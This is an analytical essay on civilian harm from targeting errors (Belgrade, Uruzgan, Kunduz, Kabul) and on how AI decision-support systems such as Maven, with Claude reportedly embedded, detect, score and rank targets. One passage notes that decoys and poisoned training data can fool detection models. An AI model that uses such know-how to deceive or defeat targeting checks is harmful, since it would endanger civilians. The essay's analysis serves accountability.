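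The no-strike list should have been the last protection. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that mentioned it still gave the old site, about four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the telephone book. A 1997 intelligence report also gave the right address, but nobody copied it into the databases. Pickering acknowledged that the target database and the no-strike list were not independent, so the same outdated record appeared in both. The second record looked like confirmation but added no evidence, as with a repeated report from Curveball.

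Tenet said the databases were neglected because they existed "to catalog targets not non-targets". He also described their upkeep as unrewarding work that managers cut first when money was short. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reported that Tenet had listed the state of the databases among his main concerns two months before the bombing.

Both accounts emphasise that an up-to-date embassy record would have exposed the mistake. It would have done so only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the officer's lines had ended at a block of flats, even a perfect no-strike list might not have stopped the attack. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre (1999), addressed the first error directly by proposing that the target folder state how the analyst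 located the building. He believed senior officers would have questioned the method if they had known about it.

One intelligence officer questioned the location. He had heard about the target by chance and remembered information that placed the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found evidence that supported his doubt. He could not pass it on before he left for two days of training, and he did not yet know that the directorate was on the strike list. When he returned on Friday afternoon, he learned that the attack was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, so he raised his concern with another officer in Naples, who told him that the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe later recalled understanding him to mean that the building still belonged to the directorate,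 even if it was not the headquarters.

The officer who doubted the target spoke only to colleagues at his own level, and nobody told the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. He suspected that it was the wrong building but not that it was an embassy. A commander who heard such a vague objection might still have gone ahead, although a short delay would have done little harm because the intended target, an office building, could have been struck later.

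China's government found the American explanation unconvincing. Both accounts come from the United States, which dropped the bombs, and outsiders could not inspect the folder. In both accounts, however, the United States admits a long series of embarrassing failures in some detail.

### A convoy in Uruzgan, 2010

In the third case, early on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were on an operation near the village of Khod, in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, when three vehicles appeared in the distance. An Air Force crew in Nevada followed them for several hours with a Predator drone. American helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which carried more than 30 civilians. Up to 23 people died and 12 were injured, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), a summary of Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry.

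The ground commander believed the vehicles held insurgents trying to get around his position and reinforce others nearby. He could not see the vehicles, so he depended on what the drone crew told him. The crew decided early that the convoy was hostile. McHale found that they "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting otherwise, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quoted him describing their reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional".

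Transcripts of the crew's conversations, later made public, show how this happened. Video analysts in Florida reported seeing children near the vehicles. The crew objected, and the wording in later messages changed to "adolescents", which in that setting could mean fighters. The convoy then turned away from the American troops. This should have made an attack on them seem less likely, but the convoy could also have been trying to go around them, and the commander kept that explanation.

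Command posts in Afghanistan should have provided a second opinion, since they had more time than the commander and were in no immediate danger. McHale concluded that they functioned poorly and failed to give the commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. They therefore shared the fault with the drone crew in Nevada. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO force, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. He left the drone crew to a separate Air Force investigation.

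McHale credited the ground commander with "tactical patience" because he let the situation develop for hours before approving an attack. The delay did not help, since the people watching used the time to add detail to their first interpretation. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay on the strike by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, reports that the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned at 5:31 a.m. that he had enough fuel to stay only about five more minutes unless he received orders to fire. Waiting can protect civilians if someone uses the time to test the first interpretation, but it also uses up the fuel of aircraft that could supply another view.

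### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in the northern Afghan city of Kunduz. At least 42 people died. The Taliban had captured the city a few days earlier, and American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it. The Afghans had asked for an attack on a Taliban-occupied intelligence service building about 400 metres from the hospital.

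The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and they were on the no-strike list. According to the investigation that US Central Command published in April 2016, the gunship left early in response to an urgent call, before the crew had received a full briefing or the list. The aircraft's data link failed in flight, so headquarters could not send the missing information.

The crew believed that someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a more distant orbit, which made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the sensors pointed to an empty field. They then looked for the nearest large building that matched the description from the ground and found the hospital. After they moved closer, the same coordinates led the sensors to the correct building. By then the crew trusted the description more than the coordinates,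 and they kept the hospital as their target, although they had seen no hostile activity there.

About a minute before the gunship opened fire, the crew sent the target's coordinates to headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list, which gave the hospital's correct location, but they did not check the coordinates against it in time to see that they matched. In the Belgrade case, the list itself had the wrong address. The Kunduz attack lasted about half an hour. Charity staff began telephoning American officials during the attack, but the military did not identify the mistake until the firing had ended.

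The military disciplined 16 people. Central Command concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières said an internal inquiry was not enough and asked for an independent one, which did not take place. Its objection concerned more than the crew. Even a correct no-strike list may not protect a hospital if the aircraft takes off without it.

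### A white car in Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, American drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and destroyed it in a courtyard with a missile. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

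Ahmadi drove a white Corolla, an extremely common car in Kabul. The analysts began to follow it after it stopped at a place they associated with Islamic State, and their first error was linking it to the plot. They then mistook his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack. He collected a laptop bag that resembled the bag used at the airport. Men loaded containers into the car, and the analysts suspected these were explosives. His colleagues told New York Times reporters that the containers held water.

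Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and presented his findings in November 2021. He found mistakes in execution, confirmation bias and failures of communication, but no violation of the law of war. Video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although he said that a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. The extensive surveillance was supposed to catch such an error, but the people who watched the car and the people who approved the strike all had the same warning in mind. Nobody had the job of explaining the car's movements as those of an aid worker, and Said recommended giving someone that job.

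The same expectation affected the first damage assessment. Officials cited a second explosion after the missile hit as evidence that the car had carried a bomb. Investigators later thought a gas tank was the more likely cause. The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction based on security camera footage and interviews.

The published findings on the Kabul strike do not support some later commentary that blamed algorithms for it. Said attributed the misreading to people and did not name an algorithm as a cause. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) likewise traces both Kunduz and Kabul to operators who interpreted ambiguous information as evidence of a legitimate target. Much of the Kabul file is still secret, so nobody outside the military can rule out that software helped to process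 the video, but that is a much weaker claim than saying software picked the car.

### What overhead video cannot show

A camera above a roof cannot film the people under it. Aircraft also usually film a building for only part of the day, so they are most likely to record whatever lasts longest. As an invented example, families might take 20 minutes to enter a shelter at dusk and 20 minutes to leave at dawn. A photograph taken at a random moment would have a 3 per cent chance of showing them outside, and ten would have about a one in four chance of showing them at least once. A soldier who guards the door all day would appear in every picture. An analyst who reviews all ten photographs would probably see soldiers and no civilians, even if hundreds of people sleep there each night.

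A report that no civilians were visible means little unless it also states how likely observers were to see any who were there. At Amiriyah that chance was low at night because, as Kelly conceded, nobody was looking. It can fall further once bombing starts, because families have good reason to stay indoors and a district may then look emptier on video.

Continuous drone video solves part of this problem, and would probably have shown the families going into the Amiriyah shelter. But in Uruzgan and Kabul, crews watched the vehicles by drone for hours, often with the civilians in plain view, and still could not see intent. A man lifting a heavy container into a car looks much the same whether it holds water or explosives, and a group of men travelling together before dawn may be fighters or passengers who want to finish a long journey in daylight. Heuer advised looking for evidence that separates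 the possible explanations, but overhead video often provides little of it.

A drone's camera also has a narrow field of view when it is zoomed in. A crew following a car closely loses sight of the street around it, including a child about to run out of a gate. The crew knows what the car did while they followed it but very little about the rest of the driver's week. In Kabul, eight hours of observation covered less than one working day of a man whose neighbours and employer could have explained what he was doing.

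In several of the five cases, people who could have supplied this knowledge were available. American diplomats knew where the Chinese embassy was, and staff at headquarters had the Kunduz hospital's coordinates. More video would not have helped in either case. In Amiriyah, a source in the neighbourhood could have reported that families were there, though finding one would have been difficult and dangerous in a city that was being bombed and was controlled by Saddam Hussein's police.

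### How often misidentification explains civilian harm

Five notorious strikes cannot show how common such mistakes are, and larger counts give very different answers. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, did much of the early work on this question. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The collateral damage estimate takes the target's identity as given, so it can help prevent only the other half.

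The Pentagon's figures for the 1999 air campaign look much better, but they leave nearly half the cases of unintended damage unexplained. Hamre told Congress that NATO had attacked over 900 targets and caused unintended damage in 30 instances. In ten of these, the weapon hit the right target but also killed civilians, as when a train reached a railway bridge just before the bomb did. Human error led to the wrong target in three cases, and equipment failed in two. Hamre counted the embassy separately, and the cause of the remaining 14 was still unknown.

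Wrong targets account for at least 4 of the 30 instances, or 13 per cent. If human error led to a wrong target in all 14 unexplained cases, the number rises to 18, or 60 per cent. Hamre gave these figures only weeks after the war, so the uncertainty was reasonable, but the range is too wide to show how often identification failed.

He also said that the system had located 99.9 per cent of the targets correctly, because the embassy was the only known case in which staff had misidentified a target while developing it. That figure reflects only the mistakes that someone discovered. China could be relied on to report the loss of its embassy. If the same faulty method had led to a strike on an empty office, the damage assessment would probably have recorded a success.

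In December 2021 the New York Times published a review of more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military gave misidentification as the cause in only 4 per cent of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had been harmed. The newspaper's reporters visited bombed sites and interviewed survivors, and they judged misidentification a major factor in 17 per cent of the incidents at those sites. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there.

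By these figures, a strike on misidentified people harmed roughly twice as many civilians as other strikes that caused harm. One likely reason is that when analysts mistake a family for fighters, the damage estimate counts none of them as civilians, so the commander may approve a larger weapon or a strike when everyone is at home.

Part of the gap between 4 and 17 per cent comes from how the military investigated. Its assessors almost never visited the site or interviewed survivors, and relied heavily on the military's own records and video. If a family in the video had been mistaken for fighters before the strike, assessors could easily repeat the mistake. They also rejected many reports from outside the military for lack of information, so those reports never appear in the statistics on causes. A RAND assessment of the Pentagon's procedures (2022) found that military intelligence concentrates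 on the enemy, which leaves fewer resources for understanding where civilians are and what happened to them.

The journalists' figure has weaknesses too. They could visit only some of the sites, and those they visited were not a random sample. Survivors may not know about a fighter next door, or may have reasons not to mention him. Every count also depends on definitions. If Amiriyah did contain a command centre, one researcher could record it as a correct target with undetected civilians, and another could record it as a misidentified shelter.

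The Afghan research and the New York Times review cover different wars, years, enemies and kinds of operation, so 50 per cent and 17 per cent are not estimates of the same quantity. Neither supports the view that misidentification is rare. The 4 per cent figure is the least reliable of the three, because the organisation that made the mistakes also decided whether it had made them, mostly from the same evidence.

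Crootof also reports from the Afghan research that as special operations missions harmed civilians less often, a larger share of them succeeded. This does not prove that one trend caused the other, since units may have become more skilled in general. But both trends are consistent with better identification, which would spare civilians and find more of the people the missions were looking for.

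## What does an AI targeting system do?

In the strikes on Belgrade, Kunduz and Uruzgan, some of the people who could have exposed the mistake were in a different place from those who made it. An AI targeting system is meant to bring information from different places together on one screen. It usually consists of several programs, only some of which use machine learning. The others look up records and do arithmetic, as military computers have done for decades.

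For this reason, Vincent Carchidi, in *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026), considers it a mistake to call the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI decision-support system for targeting, an "AI targeting system". He concedes that his picture of Maven's internal structure is partly speculative. The table shows a typical design in the order a target would pass through it.

| Part | Input | Output | What the user sees | Method |
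|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellite images, drone video | Location, label and confidence score | A box around an object | Machine learning |
| Joining records | Detections, radar tracks, intercepts, database entries | One record for each object or place | A symbol on a map | Matching rules and queries, sometimes machine learning |
| Scoring | The joined record | A number for likeness to a pattern | A score beside a name or place | Machine learning or fixed points |
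| Ranking | Candidate targets, the commander's priorities | An ordered list | The list, perhaps with reasons | Usually sorting by set weights |
| Matching to weapons | Target details, aircraft positions, fuel, munitions | Strike options | Options to compare | Mostly queries and arithmetic |
| Drafting text | Documents, detections, a question | A summary, brief or proposed plan | A chat window or document | Machine learning |

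### From an image to a strike option

Engineers train a detection model on images in which people have drawn boxes around objects and named them. Training adjusts the model until its boxes and labels resemble the human ones. For a new image, the model returns labeled boxes, each with a confidence score, and the software hides those below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, as does requiring a person to be more certain before identifying a target.

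Maven draws a labeled yellow box around an object in live satellite or drone video, and a person can check the label, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. The system's main attraction is the volume of imagery it can process. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Even a correct label gives little information about how an object is used, since a box marked "truck" doesn't show who owns the truck or what it carries.

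Software then has to work out which detections and reports concern the same thing. Suppose a radar records a vehicle at 10:00 and a drone films a truck 5 kilometres away at 10:10. A vehicle could plausibly cover that distance at an average of 30 kilometres an hour, so a simple rule could join the two reports. But if four other trucks were also within reach, the rule might pick the wrong one and attach a military truck's history to a farmer's. Statistical methods can compare the alternatives, and a trained model can compare the vehicles' appearance. Finding the database entry for a given set of coordinates takes only an ordinary query.

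Before Maven, analysts sometimes combined this data using printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said in 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting the data and 3 per cent analysing it. That is an advocate's rough estimate, but the time spent collecting data explains why a single map appealed to analysts even before it included predictions.

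Scoring compares a person or place with a pattern that known targets share. An analyst can write the pattern by hand, for instance by giving a building two points for a guarded gate and three for an intercepted military call. A machine-learning system calculates the points from past examples. Israel's Lavender system reportedly scored people in Gaza this way. A high score means only that someone resembles the examples, so a taxi driver whose customers include fighters might get one.

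Learned and hand-written parts often work together. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) analyses MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, which combines data from many sensors. Trained models recognise objects in its images and extract information from text, but users write the rules that trigger an alert. If an analyst asks for a warning whenever two trucks stop at a certain building, machine learning finds the trucks and an ordinary rule sends the warning. A false alarm could come from either part, and each would need a different fix. Wood and colleagues want people to name the specific system they are praising or criticising, because an objection to one may not apply to another.

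Software that ranks targets is usually simpler than its results suggest. In an invented example, staff rate a radar workshop 8 out of 10 for importance and 2 for urgency, and a missile launcher 5 for importance and 9 for urgency. If importance counts for 80 per cent of the total and urgency for 20, the workshop comes first, with 6.8 points to 5.8. If the two count equally, the launcher comes first, with 7 points to 5. The calculation uses no machine learning. An officer who sees only the finished list may not realise how much its order depends on the weights.

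The next step is to pair the target with an aircraft and a weapon. A drone 20 kilometres away flying at 200 kilometres an hour would arrive in 6 minutes, and a jet 120 kilometres away flying at 800 would take 9. The software can then exclude the drone if it lacks the fuel or the right missile. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives a similar calculation, of an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, as an example of what older support software does without AI. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen.

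Maven may also use less transparent methods here. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Guardian report that the system factors in a weapon's past performance against comparable targets before recommending it, and uses "automated reasoning" to assess whether a strike would be lawful. That phrase could describe anything from a checklist to a language model's output.

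The choice of weapon affects the people nearby as well as the target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which a target is about to move and an analyst asks for new options using only forces already in position. The system offers a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the collateral damage estimate. The officers must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the greater risk to civilians. They can do that properly only if the estimate is based on a correct record of who is in the area.

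The last part is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary language. According to Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, Maven users can analyse documents they upload and consult AI assistants that draw on their organisation's own information. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said such models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop plans.

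A chat window can make it hard to tell which program produced an answer. If an officer asks for all radar sites within 50 kilometres of a port, the language model may only translate the request into a database query. If the officer asks which of those sites the enemy is probably still using, the model may generate the assessment itself. Both answers could appear in the same list format.

### From labelling drone video to the Maven Smart System

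The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The software's first job was to label objects in that video. American forces began using it in Somalia that December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. That investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

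Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, which specialises in combining data from different sources, took over as the main contractor. According to the Russian summary in Mail.ru's *WP*, the Washington Post reported that American forces used earlier versions of the system during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and to support Israel after October 7, 2023. This means the software was in use around the time of the Kabul drone strike, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to follow Zemari Ahmadi's car.

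"Maven" now refers both to the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in images, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see those detections alongside other data. CSIS reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected its version to 179 data sources in 2024. These sources include drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and written reports. Defence officials say the platform processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

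Palantir gradually extended the platform from finding objects to planning attacks. A May 2024 contract opened it to thousands of users at five major US military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In June 2025 it gained a direct connection to the Army's flight-planning software (Sandboxx News, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). NATO bought a version that year and declared it fully ready in June 2026, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces (UA.News, *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters*).

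By March 2026, staff could go from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system", according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. They had previously used eight or nine. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that the system can review damage reports after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. Because battle damage assessment directly informs the next round of targeting, a wrong judgement about one strike could affect the choice of the next target.

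In a memo of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, an approved purchase with long-term funding. He also moved its oversight to Stanley's office. Until then, that office had paid for the licences and managed the text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, produced the models that recognise objects.

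The number of Maven users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Many of them may never choose a target. The Marine Corps, for example, also uses Maven to file routine situation reports. Stanley's statement that Maven helped the US strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't separate the targets that machine learning found from those already in the database.

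### What did Claude do?

Claude is a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would make Claude available on classified networks, and Claude became part of Maven. Maven already had detection models, a map and tools for choosing weapons, so Forecast International regards Claude as a significant but not necessary addition. Forecast International also states that Claude did not detect objects in Maven's imagery.

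Reports disagree about whether Claude proposed targets. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Forecast International similarly says Claude coordinates the other modules without directly recommending targets. A summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) calls it Maven's natural-language interface.

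Other accounts describe a larger role. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of a particular type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders. In *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report of 5 October 2026 republished by MyJoyOnline, sources said that data from Maven went into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential military targets. Officials also often used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

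Separating the claims about Maven from the claims about Claude resolves some of this disagreement. The combined system could produce a ranked list of radar stations even if Claude only translated an officer's request into a query. The BBC's account is harder to reconcile with the others because it links the language models themselves to finding potential targets. But "potential target" and "point of interest" may both mean a place that an officer has not yet examined or nominated.

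The evidence suggests that Claude influenced which places officers looked at and what they read about them, but it doesn't establish that Claude nominated targets on its own. Logs showing where each entry on a strike list came from could settle the question, but they are not public. Palantir says that people select and approve all targets, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. That may well be true, but officers who approve every target can still depend on a model for the list of candidates.

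Claude's position changed in 2026 because of a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply chain risk the following week, and Anthropic went to court.

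Claude stayed in use during the war. Stanley said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster.

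The BBC's sources contradict part of this. They said the military was still using Claude in the last days of September, including in operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael may have been describing the official plan while some units kept the old tools, but neither side has published enough to show this. Anyone investigating a strike would need the dates to establish which model had written the summary an officer read. Users' preferences for ChatGPT or Grok do not show which model makes fewer mistakes.

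### Ukraine's shared map

Delta, by contrast, is a shared digital map that Ukrainian volunteers and military engineers developed. Soldiers can open it on a laptop or phone. Frontline units, drone crews and other observers add the enemy positions they see, and other units can act on them. Another Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, offers a reported target to the artillery unit best placed to hit it. Both were useful before they used much machine learning, because their main job was to pass along human observations quickly.

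This design suits a front line where most targets are vehicles and troops that have just moved. An old record of a building's use matters less if the target is a tank that a drone crew filmed five minutes ago. But a mistaken observer can put a false marker on everyone's map. If two units report the same tank from slightly different positions, the map may show two tanks, so Delta also depends on joining records correctly.

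The American company Clearview AI also offered Ukraine a more specialised tool, facial recognition software, and claimed to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the software's overall reliability unclear.

### How a system inherits the errors in its database

Maven and similar systems depend more on stored records. Forecast International thinks Maven probably draws on the classified material that staff have traditionally kept in target databases. If so, an error in that material can pass through every later step, even when each program works as intended.

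Suppose the database still lists the warehouse as a radar workshop, but the building is now a clinic. The detection model correctly finds two vans outside. The joining software links them to the database entry for those coordinates, and the building's score rises because vans fit the pattern of a working repair site. The building moves up the list because radars are a priority. A language model then writes that recent vehicle activity suggests the workshop is still operating.

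The officer now sees a detection, a score, a high rank and a fluent summary. The only new evidence behind them is the vans, which fit a clinic just as well, and the rest comes from the old entry. Yet the four outputs look like four reasons to strike. American analysts made a similar mistake when they took repeated reports from Curveball as confirmation, but here the repetition happens inside the software, where the officer is less likely to notice it.

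Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force even while a person remains formally in control. Preliminary findings on the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, show the underlying problem. The Defense Intelligence Agency data that reached Central Command still labelled the building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check older entries like this against recent imagery. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

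CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, and points out that people validate the labels its models produce. At the warehouse, that check would confirm that the vans were labelled correctly, but it would not test the database entry, which did not come from a detection model.

A targeting system can be built to check whether its records are out of date, and the simplest check needs no machine learning. An ordinary query can find every entry that nobody has reviewed for two years and hold it back until someone reviews it. The query depends on accurate review dates, however, and correcting a spelling mistake might make an old entry look newly reviewed. A trained model could also compare old and new images and flag a fence or a playground that has appeared since the last review, though it would miss a change of use that happened indoors. Neither check appears in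 Palantir's list of Maven's main functions, as CSIS reproduces it, but the list is not exhaustive, and either could be part of the listed function "target management".

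## What mistakes do the models themselves make?

An accurate database prevents errors that come from bad data, but a targeting system's models can still make their own, such as marking a rock as a building or scoring a taxi driver as a fighter. Human analysts make similar errors in most cases, but for different reasons, so a check that catches the mistakes of a tired or biased analyst may not catch those of a faulty model.

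### Snow, jungle and camouflage

A detection model learns whatever patterns go with each label in its training images. If most of the tanks in those images stand on yellow sand, the sand may become part of the pattern. The model can then miss a tank in snow, even though any soldier would recognise it.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, according to a summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date, since they describe models that are at least two years old.

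Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Project Maven in 2026, gives newer figures, though most of them also describe earlier years. She told The Wire China that models which had worked in the desert were at most 30 per cent accurate in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models missed objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for battle damage assessment.

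The scores in Ukraine recovered after the Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv and had their contractors retrain the models. But this took time, and models are likely to be least suited to a war in its opening days. Training one model can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Sometimes nobody has kept the images. The US Navy used to wipe the hard drives of its submarine-hunting aircraft after every mission, and the Maven team met some resistance before it obtained the data. Assaad and Dorsey argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield either.

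Manson's most recent example is ship recognition. Since 2023 the US military has collected a huge number of images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

"Accuracy" can also mean several things. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week after combat trials of Maven's first model began, it could identify people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both may be true. If a camera films 100 vehicles, and the model detects 80 of them but also mistakes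 100 rocks for vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but about 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a sector measuring 20 by 20 kilometres would contain 4,000 false detections. If the sector also held 50 real vehicles and the model found 30 of them, fewer than one in a hundred detections would be correct before anyone filtered them. A figure such as 60 per cent does not account for false detections if it measures only the share of real objects the model found.

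The human figure of 84 per cent comes from one group of analysts, and others might do better or worse on different images. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge whether its models were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

An enemy can deliberately change the conditions a model faces. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Decoys can cause false positives by displaying features that the model associates with real targets. An enemy might also corrupt the training data, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn can create faults that are hard to detect.

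People also fall for camouflage and decoys, and analysts who move to an unfamiliar country misread what they see there. But an experienced analyst can usually recognise a tank in new surroundings, or report that the picture is too poor to judge. A detection model normally returns a label and a score unless its engineers have given it a way to abstain. Because many users share the same model, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. Retraining the model once can also correct the fault for all of them, whereas what one analyst learns may never reach the others.

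### Searching for a few people among millions

Even a model that performs equally well in all conditions will raise many false alarms when it is used to find something rare. Suppose 20,000 of a territory's 1,000,000 adults are fighters, and a model flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. About a third of the people on the list are civilians, and 2,000 fighters are missing from it.

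The share of civilians among the people a classifier flags depends heavily on how many fighters there are and how often the classifier wrongly flags a civilian, and both numbers may be uncertain in a war.

| | 20,000 fighters, 1% of civilians flagged | 20,000 fighters, 2% of civilians flagged | 2,000 fighters, 1% of civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 18,000 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
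| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 19,600 | 9,980 |
| Civilians as a share of the list | 35% | 52% | 85% |

The classifier in the first column is 98.8 per cent accurate, because it sorts 988,200 of the million adults correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate. For the same reason, an error rate such as the 10 per cent reported for Israel's Lavender system means little unless one knows whether it is a share of the people flagged or of everyone examined.

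If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, a second test with the same error rates would reduce the 9,800 wrongly flagged civilians to 98 and would miss another 1,800 fighters. But if the second test relies on the same phone records, it may repeat most of the first test's mistakes and remove hardly anyone from the list.

The same arithmetic applies to a real experiment by the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the United States. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of secret slides from June 2012 that became public three years later, describes a search for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA knew of seven couriers' phones and wanted to find others used in similar ways among about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan.

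The agency used metadata, which records when and where a phone connects but not what people say. It measured 80 features of each phone's behaviour, including how many different cell towers the phone used and how many calls it received a day. The agency's most successful classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees built from different parts of the data. To test it, the analysts left out one known courier at a time, trained the classifier on the others and on random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had left out. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers.

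When set to find half the couriers, the NSA's classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that this would mean about 99,000 false positives among 55 million phones. After the NSA added more phones to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 phones. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, but if there were 100, the improved classifier would find 50 of them, and about one in 90 flagged phones would belong to a courier.

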